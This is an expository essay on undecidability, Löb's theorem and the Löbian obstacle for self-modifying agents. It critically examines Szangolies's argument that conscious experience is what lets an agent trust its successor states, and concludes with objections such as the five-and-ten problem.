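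In the formal part of the paper, Baek defines a good action, interpreted as a free one, as "an arbitrary Turing machine" (a simple mathematical model of a computer running a program). Baek then appeals to Rice's theorem, which extends the Halting Problem to other questions about behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell which do. Baek concludes that nobody can compute anything significant about an arbitrary machine, and therefore that nobody can decide whether a good action is good.

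But arbitrary machines are not a special kind of machine. When a geometry teacher says "take an arbitrary triangle", she means that the argument will apply to every triangle. Rice's theorem means that no single method works for every machine, but many particular machines are still easy to predict, such as one that prints "yes" and stops. The definition also conflicts with Baek's starting claim, because any function that a Turing machine computes is computable by definition. So the paper assumes, without proving it, that free actions are uncomputable.

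Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, offers a definition of autonomy that doesn't mention undecidability. An agent is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- It has internal states that its current input does not completely determine.
- Its own internal logic helps to generate its actions.
- It can both read from its environment and write to it.

Azadi then argues that any autonomous system that can achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can. To prove this, Azadi matches each internal state of a universal computer, one that can run any program, to a state of the agent. The agent follows the computer's rules and uses the environment as its memory. Whether the agent ever reaches a certain state then depends on whether its program halts, so no method can determine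 this for every starting point.

This shows that some agents that fit the definition are Turing-complete, but not that all of them are. A robot vacuum cleaner that removes dirt as it moves and turns alternately left and right when it hits a wall seems to meet all three conditions, but it has only a few internal states and couldn't run most programs. The proof avoids such cases by giving the agent the rules of a universal computer. The requirement that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals might exclude the vacuum cleaner, but then it comes close to assuming what Azadi wants to prove. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real agents lack. Azadi also denies that any AI system can have genuine agency, but takes this claim from the biologist Johannes Jaeger and not from the theorems, which would apply to a suitably programmed computer.

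Neither paper's formal definitions mention experience. Even if Azadi's theorem held for every agent, the undecidability would not stop an agent from acting. A universal computer looks up its next step in a finite table of rules, then takes that step whether or not anyone could predict how the run will end.

### What a system can prove about itself

An agent might still be unable to act if it first had to prove something about its own reasoning. Mathematicians study proofs using formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has undecidable sentences, which it can neither prove nor refute. He gave each formula and each proof a code number, so that sentences about numbers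 could also be read as sentences about proofs. One of these sentences amounts to "this system is consistent". Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove this sentence about itself.

Martin Löb published a related theorem in 1955. All the theorems of ordinary arithmetic are true, so one might expect arithmetic to be able to prove, of any sentence S, that if S is provable then S is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only when it already proves S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes □S for "S is provable in the system". In this notation, Löb's theorem is:

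If the system proves □S → S, then it proves S.

The proof uses a sentence B that is provably equivalent to "if B is provable, then S", or □B → S. Gödel's methods supply such a sentence for every S. The proof also relies on three facts about the system. Whenever it proves A, it proves □A. It proves that if A and "A → C" are both provable, then so is C. And it proves □A → □□A. Now suppose that the system proves □S → S. Then it also proves each of these lines:

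1. □B → □(□B → S), because B implies □B → S.
2. □B → □□B, by the last of the three facts.
3. □B → □S, from lines 1 and 2, because if "□B → S" and "□B" are both provable then so is S.
4. □B → S, from line 3 and the supposition that □S → S.
5. B, because B is equivalent to line 4.
6. □B, because the system has just proved B.
7. S, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is a falsehood, such as 0 = 1, the example in Arbital's *Löb's theorem*. Since arithmetic can refute 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 ("if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1") amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore prove this sentence. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

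These theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but another system may be able to prove what the first cannot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, any sentence that one system cannot prove is provable in some other system, if only because the other system can have it as an axiom. A less trivial example is Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. The proof uses a stronger principle of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

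### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent could trust an improved version of itself that it was about to build. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action leads to its goal. Suppose its goal is to keep the plants in a greenhouse alive through the winter. It proves that turning on the heater will keep them alive tonight, so it may turn on the heater. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because this proof is about heaters and plants, not about what T can prove.

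The agent then considers handing the greenhouse over to a faster successor that uses the same system T and the same criterion. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because the point of building a cleverer successor is that it will think of things the agent has not. So the agent needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action keeps the plants alive.
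2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will keep the plants alive.

The agent can establish the first premise by inspecting the successor's design. But the agent reasons in T, and T cannot prove the second premise unless T is inconsistent. Suppose T proved "if T proves that opening the windows in a frost keeps the plants alive, then it does". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that opening the windows in a frost does keep them alive. The same would be true of every other action, so a system that proved the second premise in general would be useless as a guide. Without that premise, though, the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as strongly as itself. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the agent just leaves itself running, since the agent that looks after the greenhouse tomorrow will also reason in T.

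A stronger agent could approve the successor. Let T+1 be T plus axioms that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+1 has the second premise as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can use the argument only for agents that reason in something weaker than T, and each later generation must be weaker still. For the line to last a hundred generations, the first agent needs a hundred layers of these axioms. Starting at one of the transfinite levels that Lipman used to describe an agent's options doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

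Traced back from the last generation, this is a regress in which every ancestor needs a stronger system than its descendants. Some people have used it to argue that agency needs consciousness, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated it as a technical problem and found some ways around it. The regress concerns whether an agent can approve its successor. Even if the agent can't prove that its successor will be reliable, it can still prove that the heater will work and turn it on.

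### Methods, proofs and predictions

People often confuse these results, partly because "undecidable" has two meanings. A problem is undecidable if no method gives the right answer in every case, whereas a sentence is undecidable if a particular system can neither prove nor refute it. The Busy Beaver numbers illustrate the difference. The nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine that has n internal states, starts with a blank memory and eventually halts. No program can compute this number for every n. If one could, it would solve the Halting Problem for machines that start with a blank memory, because a machine still running after that many steps would never halt.

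In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a result he obtained with Adam Yedidia that ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, cannot settle the value of the 8,000th Busy Beaver number. The value is a definite whole number, so a program with its digits written into it prints the right answer. In that sense a method exists for this single case, but ZF cannot prove that the program is the right one.

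A choice can also be impossible to predict without being undecidable in either sense. The woman who defies the display has only two options, and once she has taken the pear anyone can see which she chose. Prokopenko and colleagues distinguish undecidability from chaos, which is another obstacle to prediction. A chaotic system is so sensitive to its starting point that a tiny measurement error ruins the forecast. If a system's long-term behaviour is undecidable, even perfect knowledge of its starting point gives no general way to predict that behaviour.

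Many agents never have to deal with these problems. A planner that can take one of three actions at each step and looks four steps ahead has 81 sequences to compare. It scores each one, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest score. It always finishes, because its loop runs 81 times and stops, and anyone who reads the program can prove this. The planner takes its own later actions into account, but it doesn't have to predict them first, because choosing a sequence includes choosing them. It may choose badly, for example if a promising sequence leads to disaster at the fifth step. Looking further ahead helps, but the number of sequences grows quickly. With twenty steps there are nearly 3.5 billion, which would take about an hour to compare at a million a second.

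The agent that acts only on proof has no such limit. It can generate the proofs of T one after another, and it will eventually find a proof that an action will keep the plants alive if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no method can determine in every case whether there is a proof. The agent might therefore wait indefinitely if it had to rule out one action before considering the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark that humans act without solving the general halting problem, so a design that requires an agent to solve it demands too much.

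## How does the argument from undecidability to consciousness run?

The Löbian obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff faced in designing machines may also affect minds. A mind that learns something becomes slightly different, which is a bit like building a successor. In *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality*, the physicist Jochen Szangolies (2021) argues that conscious experience lets a mind overcome the obstacle. On his account, a mind cannot prove that its next state will reason correctly. Some fact about the mind has to settle the matter without a proof, and facts of this kind are what we experience.

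He developed the argument over several papers. The first, *Von Neumann Minds: Intentional Automata* (2015), was about how thoughts get their meaning and did not appeal to experience. In a 2020 article, he brought in experience to explain what makes a physical process one computation rather than another. He added most of the logic in the 2021 paper.

### A picture that needs a viewer

John Locke compared the mind to a camera obscura, a dark room where light from a small hole throws a picture of the outside world onto the opposite wall. Having such a picture in her head seems to explain how the woman in the kitchen reaches for the apple, since she can use it to work out where the apple is, but someone then has to look at the picture. She understands a paper map by forming a mental representation of it. If she also had to understand her mental picture by forming a representation of it, she would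 need a second picture, then a third, and so on. This is called the homunculus regress, from the Latin for "little man", because it is as if a little man in her head looked at the picture, with an even smaller man in his head.

The regress threatens any simple account of intentionality, which means aboutness and has little to do with doing something on purpose. A thought about an apple has intentionality, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so do the words and pictures people use to convey their thoughts. Conscious Entities' *Jochen's Intentional Automata* (2016), a summary of the first paper, says that words and pictures are easier to explain because they get their meaning from the people who use them. If a thought got its meaning this way, it would need a user whose thoughts already meant something.

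Treating a thought as its own user leads to another regress. A state that represented itself completely would have to represent the fact that it represents itself, then the fact that it represents that, and so on. Similarly, a map on the kitchen wall that showed everything in the kitchen would have to show itself, with a smaller map on it, without end.

### A machine that copies itself

Preformationists in seventeenth-century biology faced a similar problem. They thought that a living thing grows from a tiny, complete version of itself. To be able to reproduce once grown, the tiny version must contain an even tinier one, which must contain another, and so on without end.

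The mathematician John von Neumann found a way for a machine to copy itself without containing a smaller copy. The machine has a tape with a description on it and three working parts:

- A constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- A duplicator copies a description without interpreting it.
- A supervisor runs the constructor and then the duplicator.

Suppose the tape describes these three parts. The constructor follows the tape to build three new parts, and the duplicator copies the tape. The result is a second machine that can do the same. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the duplicator copies it without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a page.

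*The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) points out that all known life works roughly like this, although von Neumann had the idea before biologists knew the molecular details. A cell reads its DNA to build proteins, and it also copies the DNA when it divides. A computer file does none of the work when it is copied, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a self-reproducing machine has to make the copy itself, though von Neumann allowed it to pick up parts from its surroundings.

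The counterpart in programming is a quine, a program whose only output is its own text. Here is a version in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the instruction itself. The words in quotation marks work like von Neumann's tape, since they supply both the instruction and the quotation that follows it.

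A program that can reproduce its own text can also examine it. Szangolies gives an example that measures its own length and then searches its text for a question mark. If it finds one, it writes that it will copy itself and does so. Otherwise it writes that it won't. He warns against reading too much into this, because a program can write "Socrates is mortal" without believing it. A quine also relies on a computer to run it, whereas von Neumann's machine builds its copy itself.

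### From copying to thinking

Szangolies imagines that a pattern of activity in the brain works like von Neumann's machine. When the woman sees the apple, the pattern's tape changes. The next time the pattern copies itself, the new version includes a trace of the apple, and her state of mind has changed. The pattern can also build things other than copies of itself, such as a pattern of activity in the motor cortex that makes her arm reach out.

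The pattern is supposed to represent the apple without an inner observer to look at it. In the 2015 version, this depended on a theory that meaning comes from action. In his replies to Conscious Entities, he illustrates the theory with Pavlov's dogs, which salivate when they hear a bell. Salivating is a sensible response to food but not to a bell, so the bell stands for food. But it stands for food only to Pavlov, who is watching, because all the dog knows is that it has started to salivate.

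A self-copying pattern is meant to have meaning without a third party to interpret it. On this account, one pattern means something to another if it causes the other to build something, and its meaning is the thing built. A pattern that causes itself to build something therefore means something to itself.

At first, though, such a pattern represents only itself. Its tape may carry a trace of the apple, but it isn't obvious how this could amount to a belief about an apple. The 2021 paper tries to explain this with logic. Von Neumann's constructor has access to a general-purpose computer, so the pattern can prove theorems about itself, including the trace on its tape. It can then try to work out which action would achieve its goal.

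### Changing one's mind

The rule for acting comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whose agent acts if and only if it can prove that the action leads to its goal. Szangolies loosens the rule slightly. His agent may also do things that leave the world much as it was, so that it doesn't have to stay inactive when it can't find a way to achieve the goal. Write p for "I take this action", q for "the goal is achieved or nothing changes", and □ for "I can prove that". The action criterion is then:

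p ↔ □(p → q)

The double arrow means "if and only if". The criterion is self-referential because whether the agent acts depends on what it can prove about the consequences of acting. The agent can reason about the criterion because, like a quine, it has access to its own description.

Whenever an agent changes its mind, it builds the next version of itself, which is also an action and so runs into the Löbian obstacle. The next version may see things the current one has not, and the current one cannot prove that a successor with the same formal system will reason correctly about them.

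Giving each version a stronger system than the next would again avoid this problem, but then even a small change would weaken the mind. If the woman's mind has changed a million times since birth, it must have started a million levels stronger than it is now. Szangolies sees this as another homunculus regress, with stronger and stronger formal systems in place of the little men.

### Removing the self-reference

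Before he deals with this regress, he uses another theorem to explain what the agent's states are about. Consider the sentence "This sentence is not provable", where "provable" means provable in a particular system. The sentence refers to itself, but it is equivalent to one that does not, "The system is consistent":

- If the system is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including this one. Both sentences are then false.
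- If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence. If it did, it could also prove that the sentence is provable, which contradicts the sentence. Both sentences are then true.

The modal fixed point theorem generalises this. If a sentence p is equivalent to a formula that mentions p only inside claims about what is provable, then p is also provably equivalent to a formula that does not mention p, called its modal fixed point. The restriction to claims about provability is needed because "This sentence is false" would have to be true if and only if it was false, so it has no fixed point.

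The action criterion meets the restriction, since p appears on the right only inside □(p → q). Its fixed point is □q, "I can prove that the goal is achieved or nothing changes". To check this, first suppose that the agent can prove q:

1. It can then prove p → q, because if q is true, it is true whether or not the agent acts.
2. So, by the criterion, the agent acts.

Now suppose that the agent acts:

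1. By the criterion, it can prove p → q.
2. It can check that proof, so it can also prove that it can prove p → q.
3. It knows the criterion, so from this it can prove p, that it acts.
4. From p and p → q, it can prove q.

The agent therefore acts if and only if it can prove q:

p ↔ □q

Here q describes the world after the action. Szangolies concludes that the state of mind that leads to an action is about the outcome the action is meant to produce. When the woman reaches for the apple, the state that makes her reach is equivalent to a belief that there is an apple on the table and that eating it will nourish her. In this model, to believe something is to have proved it. Her state of mind started out as a pattern that describes itself, but the equivalent formula mentions only the goal and the world. The agent can prove the equivalence itself, so the meaning doesn't depend on an observer like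 Pavlov.

So far, the argument hasn't involved experience. It also hasn't removed the regress of stronger systems, because the agent still can't prove that its next version will reason correctly.

### The box with switches and lamps

Experience came into the theory through a different problem, that of what makes a physical process a particular computation. Szangolies imagined a box with four switches and three lamps in the 2020 article and used it again in the 2021 paper. Setting the switches turns on some of the lamps. Suppose someone sets the switches to up, down, down, up, and the lamps are then off, on, on.

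She might take the first two switches as one binary number, the other two as a second, and the lamps as the answer. If "up" and "on" stand for 1, the switches show 10 and 01, which are binary for 2 and 1, and the lamps show 011, which is 3. The box seems to be adding. But she could also let "up" and "on" stand for 0, or read the digits from right to left:

| Reading | Numbers on the switches | Answer on the lamps | What the box computes |
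|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" and "on" are 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 | The sum |
| "Up" and "on" are 0 | 1 and 2 | 4 | The sum plus one |
| "Up" and "on" are 1, right to left | 1 and 2 | 6 | A function with no familiar name |

Each reading works for all sixteen settings of the switches, and nothing about the box makes one reading the right one. John Searle and Hilary Putnam have made more extravagant claims of this kind. Searle argued that the wall of his office was complicated enough to count as running WordStar, an early word processor. Putnam argued that a stone lying in the sun could count as carrying out the steps of any machine with finitely many states. The box is a more convincing example because an engineer might use any of the three readings.

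Something therefore has to supply the reading. Suppose a brain or a second machine does so by carrying out another computation. Its physical states would also fit several readings, so something else would have to settle which computation it was carrying out, and so on without end. Szangolies concludes that interpretation cannot be a computation. A mind therefore can't interpret itself just by running a quine either, because what the quine computes also depends on an interpretation.

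Szangolies takes the idea of a reading from abstraction/representation theory, an account of when a physical system computes. According to the theory, something must connect the system's physical states with abstract objects such as numbers, but it doesn't have to be a person. Stepney and Kendon (2020) argue in *The representational entity in physical computing* that a bacterium can do it. Szangolies adds to the theory the claim that experience makes the connection. *The Abstraction Fallacy* defends a similar view, that symbolic computation requires an experiencing agent to divide continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states.

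### Axioms and intrinsic properties

The box is an example of an older problem. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can infer only the structure of the external world from perception, meaning how things are related to each other but not what they are like in themselves. Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Suppose all we know about three things is that some relation puts them in order. Any three things fit this description, because we can always define a relation that orders them, such as one that puts an apple before a pear and the pear before a teapot. So we have learned only how many things there are.

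A common answer is that we know more than structure, because experience makes us directly aware of some intrinsic properties, the properties that things have in themselves. The philosopher William Seager supports this answer with an analogy from mathematics. The axioms of arithmetic describe how numbers are related. A model of the axioms is a collection of objects, with relations between them, that makes all the axioms true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.

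If a sentence is true in every model of the axioms of arithmetic, the axioms prove it. They neither prove nor refute the sentence "This sentence is not provable", so it must be true in some models and false in others. When we talk about the whole numbers, we mean the ordinary ones, although the axioms don't single them out. Seager infers that our grasp of the numbers goes beyond the axioms. He thinks we must similarly have some grasp of the world that goes beyond its structure.

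In this analogy, axioms correspond to structure, and a model of the axioms corresponds to intrinsic properties. Szangolies applies the analogy to the box. A full description of the box and its computation includes the possible states of the switches and lamps, the rules of arithmetic for 0 and 1, and a list of which state stands for which number. If we replace "up stands for 1" with "up stands for 0", and change the other entries to match, we get a different model of the same axioms. The difference can affect what an agent does. If a switch is down and the agent wants it to show 1, the agent has to flip it under the first model and leave it alone under the second.

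### Having a belief without proving it

Szangolies then applies this analogy to the regress of stronger systems. The agent has to approve a next version that reasons as strongly as it does. According to Szangolies, the fixed point of this approval amounts to the claim that their shared system is consistent. The agent can't prove this claim, which is true in some models of the axioms and false in others. But the agent is a concrete thing as well as a set of axioms, so it corresponds to one particular model, in which the claim is either true or false. If Seager's analogy holds, the agent's intrinsic properties determine whether the claim is true.

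Szangolies argues that this is enough. The fixed point is a claim about what the agent believes, and an agent can believe something without proving that it believes it, just as a car can be red without proving that it is red. Likewise, the woman can eat the apple because she believes that apples are nourishing, without first proving that she has this belief. People often act on beliefs that have never consciously occurred to them. On this view, action depends on what is true of the agent, and the regress arises only if we ask the agent to prove it.

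Szangolies also gives a more formal version of this step, adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The agent's tape contains an explicit model of its surroundings, and the agent reasons in set theory, which can express the claim that a sentence is true in a model. The agent can then prove that whatever its successor proves is true in this model. Szangolies acknowledges that giving the agent a model has the same effect as giving it a stronger system. He uses the model to represent the agent's access to its own intrinsic properties, and he thinks this access requires no further axioms.

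### Why the properties are felt

Even if intrinsic properties determine what the agent does, they might not be conscious. Szangolies identifies them with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He calls this "a natural leap" and gives some reasons for it, but does not try to prove it.

One reason to link an agent's trust in its next state of mind with felt qualities is that introspection seems to reveal both, while no theory captures either. The agent cannot justify this trust, because any good reason would amount to a proof that its own system is consistent. Similarly, a person who sees red knows what it is like but cannot fully explain it to someone who has never seen a colour.

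He also thinks that felt qualities do what intrinsic properties are supposed to do. On a plain blue wall with a light bulb in front of its centre, points near the centre are brighter than points further out, so the relation "brighter than" divides the wall into rings. Countless other relations hold between the same points, and a purely structural description gives no reason to pick this one. But anyone who looks at the wall sees the brightness, which singles out the relation immediately.

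If Szangolies is right, experience helps determine whether agents form a new state of mind and which actions they take. But no theory could describe how, since theories describe only structure. He thinks this explains why nobody has derived experience from a physical description of the brain. The same physical structure could go with different experiences or with none, just as the same axioms can have different models. He concludes that no reasoner, however clever, could solve the problem of explaining experience.

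### What the argument claims

The argument is a regress in which each step is the approval of a new state of mind. The regress stops at an intrinsic property that the agent experiences, so the argument is about phenomenal consciousness. It concerns a specific kind of agent, one that acts only on proofs and has to approve its own successors.

Szangolies mainly wants to explain how thoughts can be about things, and he does not state as a theorem that every agent is conscious. That conclusion would require two more premises, that every agent needs to approve its next state in this way and that only experience could take the place of the missing proof. Experience would be necessary in a very strong sense if these premises were true of every possible agent, but if they were true only of brains like ours, the argument would leave open whether other agents need it.

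He also distinguishes his argument from a more famous one that John Lucas published in 1961 and Roger Penrose later developed. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, sets out Lucas's argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine. A machine could then list all the mathematical sentences that I accept as true.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence that does not follow from the sentences on the list.
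3. But by going through Gödel's reasoning, I can see that this sentence is true. So I accept it, and it is on the list after all.
4. This is a contradiction, so my mind is not equivalent to a Turing machine.

Szangolies does not claim that minds can out-reason formal systems in this way. His agent can't reason beyond what its system can prove, but just has a belief that it cannot justify. He comes closer to Lucas's view in *Conscious experience is self-representational access to intrinsic properties*, a forum thread about the paper, where he writes that the agent knows things about itself that no theory can prove.

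He also denies that everything is conscious. A stone presumably has intrinsic properties, as all matter does, but he doesn't think these properties are experiences in themselves. They become experiences only when a self-copying pattern uses them to represent something, and a stone contains no such pattern. In the forum thread he adds that his view requires only ordinary matter and no souls, though he thinks physics can't describe matter completely.

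In the same thread, he says that a computer could not become conscious just by running the right program, but that an artificial system could be conscious if it physically contained a process equivalent to von Neumann's. The brain would have to contain such a process too. He suggests looking for it in the loops that connect the cortex with the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Perception might write a "tape" in the thalamus. The tape would produce a pattern of activity in the cortex, which would then read and change the tape. This is speculation, and he leaves open how separate patterns, each perhaps representing a single concept, could combine into a unified experience.

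## Does the undecidability argument succeed?

The theorems that Szangolies relies on are correct, so any weakness lies in how he connects them to agents and to experience. His argument works only if agents act on proofs, the rule for acting singles out an action, permission to act depends on a sentence that the agent cannot prove, and the agent feels whatever makes that sentence true.

In *Conscious experience is self-representational access to intrinsic properties*, the forum thread about his paper, he calls his model a toy model and doubts that human brains work in exactly this way. A toy model can show that something is possible. To show that agency needs consciousness, the argument would also have to rule out agents that work differently.

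### Acting without a proof

A reader of the thread asked why the self-copying pattern has to prove anything about itself before it makes a copy. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, usually runs some checks first, but programmers can skip them. Cells also copy themselves without any guarantee that the copy will work properly, and sometimes the result is cancer.

Szangolies replied that the pattern has to make sure its next version will pursue the goal. Otherwise the next version might "prove" falsehoods and work against the goal while believing that it was serving it. This is a good reason to want a proof, but an agent can act without one. For example, a woman who lends her car to her sister would like to be certain that her sister will drive safely, but she can't be, so she relies on how her sister has driven in the past.

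An agent that weighs probabilities can do the same. Suppose the agent in the greenhouse thinks its successor has a 95% chance of keeping the plants alive, while its own chance is only 80%. It can hand over the greenhouse without using the premise that caused the trouble, "whatever T proves is true". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, so Demski and colleagues tried to prove it.

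On their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. Many agents fail this test. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. After the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides at that point will refuse. If it had foreseen this before the toss, it would have wanted to modify its later self so that it would pay.

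Demski and colleagues therefore study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 without modifying itself. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to everything it might observe. If the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does, then every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the policy with self-modification.

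The proof is sound but does not show much about trust, because an agent that has settled everything in advance leaves no decisions to trust its later self with. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had wanted an agent to be able to trust a successor whose actions it couldn't predict. Demski and colleagues get closer to this with an agent that chooses one response at a time, but this agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, pressing red again is worth $4 on average and pressing green is worth $2. It may therefore end up with two reds, although two greens would have been better.

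Their main theorem has to assume such failures away. It also makes these assumptions:

- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as the same outward behaviour together with the changed response.
- Each self-modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications.
- The agent knows the rule by which it chooses, though it need not know what it will choose.
- It values a choice that it has not yet worked out at least as highly as if it already knew the best option.

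Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues say that their results are sketches and that the limits on self-modification are severe. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem is also about an agent that leaves its later self alone, which is easier than approving a new, cleverer design. But the agent doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, and none of the assumptions refers to experience.

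An agent designed around proofs can still act when it finds none. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. The machine starts with an ordinary program from its designer, which keeps interacting with its environment while another part of the machine searches for proofs. If the search never succeeds, the machine keeps running its original program.

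The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites the code that directs a language model, then tests the new version on a set of tasks instead of proving that it is better. A system can do well on the tests and badly elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues point out that the machine still depends on tests that people design, and that most attempts at self-improvement by language models soon level off. They also prove that no program can determine in general whether a modification is an improvement. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore face an undecidable problem, but they can still operate by trial and error.

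Szangolies might say that these systems have no real goals, because their states mean something only to the people who use them. In the thread he says that a calculator adds only if its symbols stand for numbers rather than, say, cats. But this is his argument about interpretation, the one with the box of switches and lamps, and it doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. If that argument fails, an agent that has to prove that its actions will succeed is just one possible design among many.

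### An apple and a radio

Suppose, though, that an agent does use the action criterion and acts if and only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal or changes nothing. The criterion is equivalent to its fixed point, □q, which doesn't mention the action. Szangolies counts this as an advantage, because it would explain why people are usually conscious of the world and not of their own mental operations. But an agent usually has several options, and the fixed point is the same for all of them.

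Let the woman in the kitchen be an agent of this kind. Her goal is to stop being hungry, so q is "my hunger ends or nothing changes". She can eat the apple (a) or turn on the radio (r), and she can do both. The criterion applies to each act:

a ↔ □(a → q)

r ↔ □(r → q)

She knows that eating the apple would end her hunger, so she can prove a → q. The rest follows:

1. By the criterion, she eats the apple. She knows the criterion, so she can also prove that she eats it.
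2. From a and a → q, she can prove q.
3. If q is true, it is true whether or not she turns on the radio. So she can prove r → q.
4. By the criterion, she turns on the radio.

She would also have to repaint the door and do anything else the criterion applies to. If she couldn't prove q, she would do none of these things. The criterion therefore can't explain why she reaches for the apple in particular.

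Suppose she can also throw the apple away (t), and she knows that this would leave her hungry, so she can prove t → not-q. The criterion permits t just as it permits r, so she can prove t, and therefore not-q. But she has already proved q. So a consistent agent cannot apply this criterion to all its acts while knowing that one of them would achieve its goal and another would prevent it.

The trouble comes from the arrow. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever B is true, even if A has nothing to do with it. It is also true whenever A is false, which leads to a similar difficulty called the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, then takes whichever note is better according to the first proof it finds. Let S be the sentence "If I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing", and suppose the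 agent looks for a proof of S before anything else:

1. If S is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because it doesn't take the ten.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove S, and it takes the five.

The agent has reasoned correctly throughout and still ends up with the smaller note.

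The criterion can be repaired, but the repairs don't help the argument. One is to weaken "if and only if" to "only if", so that a proof permits an act without requiring it, and the agent can then choose among the permitted acts by preference. This avoids the contradiction, but it removes the "if" direction, which the agent used to prove that it would act. The proof that the criterion is equivalent to □q relied on that step, and without the equivalence, Szangolies loses his explanation of what the agent's state of mind is about. Another repair is to replace the arrow with a causal claim, such as "eating the apple would end my hunger". This does favour the apple over the radio, but the claim is about apples and hunger, not about what the agent will do, so there is no self-reference to remove.

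### A licence that nobody can prove

Szangolies thinks the axioms can leave open whether □q, the sentence that licenses the agent to act, is true, as they do with Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the consistency of the system. But □q and Gödel's sentence have opposite logical forms.

Searching an endless haystack can confirm that it contains a needle, but not that it contains none. The consistency of a system is like the claim that there is no needle, since it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. This can be true although the system cannot prove it. The licence is like the claim that there is a needle, since it means that some number codes a proof of q. If such a number exists, the proof can be checked line by line in arithmetic, so arithmetic can prove the licence.

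Every true sentence of this form is provable in arithmetic. So if the licence is undecidable, it is false for the ordinary numbers, and the agent has no proof to act on. The licence may be true in models with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, where one of these extras counts as the code of a proof. But no agent could finish such a "proof", because it would have more lines than any ordinary number could count.

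The licence is closer to the sentence "This sentence is provable". Leon Henkin asked whether that sentence, H, is provable, and Löb proved his theorem to answer the question. H is equivalent to □H, so the system proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. Gödel's sentence is unprovable if the system is consistent because it contains a "not", which is absent from both Henkin's sentence and the action criterion.

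When the action is to build an equally strong successor, Szangolies says that the licence must amount to the claim that their shared system is consistent. No consistent system could prove such an equivalence:

1. An inconsistent system proves everything, including q. So if the system is inconsistent, □q is true.
2. If □q were equivalent to consistency, it would follow that the system is consistent.
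3. The system can follow this argument, so if it could prove the equivalence, it could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

Knowing that its successor was consistent would not be enough for the agent anyway, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. If one of the successor's axioms were that tomatoes thrive in a frost, it might let the greenhouse freeze and kill the plants.

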